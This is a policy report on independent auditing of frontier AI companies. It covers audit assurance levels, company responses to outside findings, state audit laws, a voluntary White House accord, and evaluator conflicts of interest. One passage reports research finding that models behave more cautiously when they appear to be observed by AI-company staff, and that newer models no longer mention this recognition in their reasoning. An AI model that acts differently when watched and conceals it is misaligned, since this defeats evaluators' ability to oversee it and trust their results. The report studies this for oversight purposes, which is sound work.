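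Auditors checking how a company uses its models internally need incident reports and conversations with staff, as well as access to the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, and whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's own association. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. That description does not clearly cover what a company's staff do with an unreleased model.

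Measuring a developer's spending on safety is easier than defining what that spending includes. An auditor could confirm from Anthropic's personnel records that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but would still have to judge whether making a product more reliable counts as making AI safer.

No audit can verify what a company will do later. An auditor might catch managers lying about their present plans, for example by finding a budget that assumes a model will go on sale regardless of its test results. But managers can describe their plans honestly and then change them. An auditor can at most make a promise easier to judge afterwards. Karnofsky's private document on when he would favour a pause would be much more useful to outsiders if an auditor held a dated copy and could later report whether Anthropic had acted on it.

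The strength of an audit also depends on how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage's organization, AVERI, promotes auditing of frontier developers. He and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

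### What companies do about bad findings

Outside evaluators do little good by finding a danger if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public signs that companies act on what outsiders find. The researchers collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

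Of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

A company could therefore fix a problem and still count as not having responded. It might keep quiet about the fix to avoid drawing attackers' attention to the flaw, or include the fix in its next model without crediting anyone. The other 25 findings make up 14% of the total. If companies credited the evaluator for every fix, they fixed only 14% of the problems. If they gave credit for half of their fixes, they fixed 28%, and if they gave it for about one in seven, they fixed all of them.

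The published reports are also an incomplete sample. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Some problems that companies fixed before release may never have appeared in a public report, and neither may some that they persuaded an evaluator to leave out. (Casper is also one of Brundage's many co-authors, so the two works are not fully independent.)

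The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs, as in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A company could start without waiting for a law by publishing a list of outside findings and what it did about each. Until companies do this, outsiders have no good way to track how well companies respond to criticism.

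### Who checks developers now

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release, with the developers' agreement. They can warn a company about a danger but can't stop it from releasing the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes giving the US government the power to block a release. A qualified third party would test the largest models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei bases the proposal on the FAA, and Boeing's history with that agency raises the question of how much of the testing the government would hand back to the developers.

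METR tests some models in partnership with their developers, partly to try out ways for outside evaluators to work with companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September as part of this work. METR has also reviewed developers' own risk assessments and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It has no legal power over the companies, so its influence depends on their cooperation and publicity.

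Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, although the company has begun trial reviews early. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September would do much more. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that they would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

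#### State laws

California's SB 53, the law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance in other states and countries.

Illinois, California and Virginia passed measures on auditing in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and includes rules on publishing the results. In California, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an audit. Virginia has so far only asked a state commission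 to recommend a licensing law.

The coalition, a campaign group whose experts advised on some of these measures, argues that auditors stake their reputations on their work. It cites Arthur Andersen as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, although Andersen had already survived the Waste Management scandal.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to introduce "robust internal controls" and have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the auditor's reports.

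The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have now agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date.

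The same statement describes controls meant to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls are a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins, but an auditor could approve them without asking whether the company would delay a profitable model.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but noted that it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Even on Londono's more favourable view, much depends on whom the companies hire.

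### Comparing the arrangements with audits that worked

Evidence from other industries suggests that how the auditor is chosen matters most. Under the accord, each company will pick its own, as in Gujarat's old system. California's register may keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one on the list. Companies have less choice among government institutes, although they can decline to work with one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Random assignment, which Gujarat later used, would be difficult until there are more auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team.

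Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. The accord's auditors will depend on fees from the companies that hire them. AVERI's proposal does not settle how to avoid this dependence, but it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators would have the best access of anyone checking a developer, if the company keeps its promise. But documents alone may not help them much. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

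Re-checking is the weakest part of all these arrangements. An external auditor can check a company's internal controls, but the accord's commitments don't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. AVERI proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms.

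The consequences of a bad finding are also uncertain. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Enron had such a committee, and it did not prevent the company's fraud. Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing the agreement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Audit Cards (2025)* argues that audits work only if the tests are rigorous and the results are used in decisions. Customers and insurers could provide some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy. They also suggest that better information from audits could make insurers more willing to cover AI risks.

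### Objections to relying on audits

Audits may be too easy to pass. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who can conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the earlier example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

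If 90% of careful developers would pass an audit and 80% of careless ones would too, a pass raises the chance that a developer is careful only from 50% to 53%. A weak audit can also do harm. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies show in court that they took reasonable care. That protection seems fair after a thorough audit, but a careless company might get the same kind from an easy one.

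Auditors can start without a perfect standard by checking facts and whether the company has kept its own promises. An auditor with access to dated records could have settled whether Google finished evaluating Deep Think before launching it, without deciding how safe it ought to be.

A harder problem is that testing methods lag behind the models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent that works alone for hours. Models may also behave differently for different users. In August researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied whom the models appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Some older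 models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not.

Chiodo's answer is to sample what a model does when it doesn't expect anyone to be looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't reveal new problems before they happen, and he admits that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Many claims about the company are less exposed to it. Whether a safeguard was on, when a test finished and who approved a launch are questions about records and people. An auditor could answer them even if nobody knew how to measure the model's abilities properly. (As companies hand more of their record-keeping to AI, this advantage may shrink.)

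Evaluators also have ties to the companies they judge. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, shares Karpf's worry about embedded evaluators and calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

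Companies and safety researchers reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating their models. Excluding them all would leave independent auditors who might miss important problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors disclose financial ties and staff wait for a period before moving between developers and auditors. Their paper shows how difficult complete separation would be, since its many authors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which all evaluate AI models.

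Finally, access creates a risk of leaks. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be very dangerous, and a company's methods are valuable to its rivals. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, as the title of *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) implies. A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to pass the test.

Developers already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. AI auditors could likewise examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices and run their tests on its computers, without taking away a copy of the model. Redactions to the auditors' report are harder to control. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to make them has "already lost the game" on safety. But publishing every detail of a weakness could help attackers,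 so it might be better for a regulator to see the full report and judge whether the company has removed too much.

### Combining a record, incentives and an audit

Imagine a developer that has reported security flaws promptly for years and once gave up $3 billion by delaying a model that had failed a safety test. It is about to release a model that could earn it $30 billion before rivals catch up. An auditor has spent two weeks testing the model's safeguards but has not seen how the company uses the model internally. The company says it will report any security flaw within two weeks, that the safeguards work, and that it will withdraw the model if a serious danger appears.

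The record is a good guide to the first claim. The company reported 38 of its last 40 flaws on time, so a reasonable forecast is a 95% chance that it will report the next one on time. The same team still does the work. Outsiders found many of the flaws, so they would probably have noticed most delays. The new prize gives the company little reason to change this routine, except when a flaw is so serious that reporting it would halt sales.

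The audit should determine whether the safeguards work, because they are new and the company has an obvious reason to praise them. An observer might start with a 60% estimate that the safeguards are adequate. If 90% of adequate safeguards and 30% of inadequate ones would pass two weeks of testing, a pass raises the estimate to 82%. If the company picked a lenient auditor and restricted the tests, so that 60% of inadequate safeguards would pass, a pass raises the estimate to only 69%. Neither result is evidence about how the company uses the model internally.

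Whether the company keeps its promise to withdraw the model depends mainly on its incentives. Its earlier $3 billion sacrifice is little evidence of commitment if breaking its word then would have cost it $8 billion in future income, because even a company that cared only about money would have accepted the delay. This time, being trusted is worth $2 billion a year to the company, or $18 billion today at a discount factor of 0.9. If there is a 50% chance that outsiders would discover it had ignored a danger, keeping the model on sale has an expected cost of $9 billion, compared with $30 billion for withdrawing it. An observer who sees a 30% chance that the company would keep its word whatever the cost should therefore put the chance of withdrawal at about 30%, despite the company's good record.

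An audit could make breaking that promise less attractive, though it can't verify the promise itself. If auditors had permanent access to incident reports and could publish what they found, the chance of discovery might rise to 90% and the expected loss to $16.2 billion, still well below the $30 billion gain from ignoring the danger. A law that let the government order dangerous models off the market might reduce that gain to $10 billion, because the sales would soon end. Without the better audit, the law would also fall just short of making withdrawal the better choice, since the company would expect to lose only $9 billion. With both, even a company that cared only about income would do better to withdraw the model.
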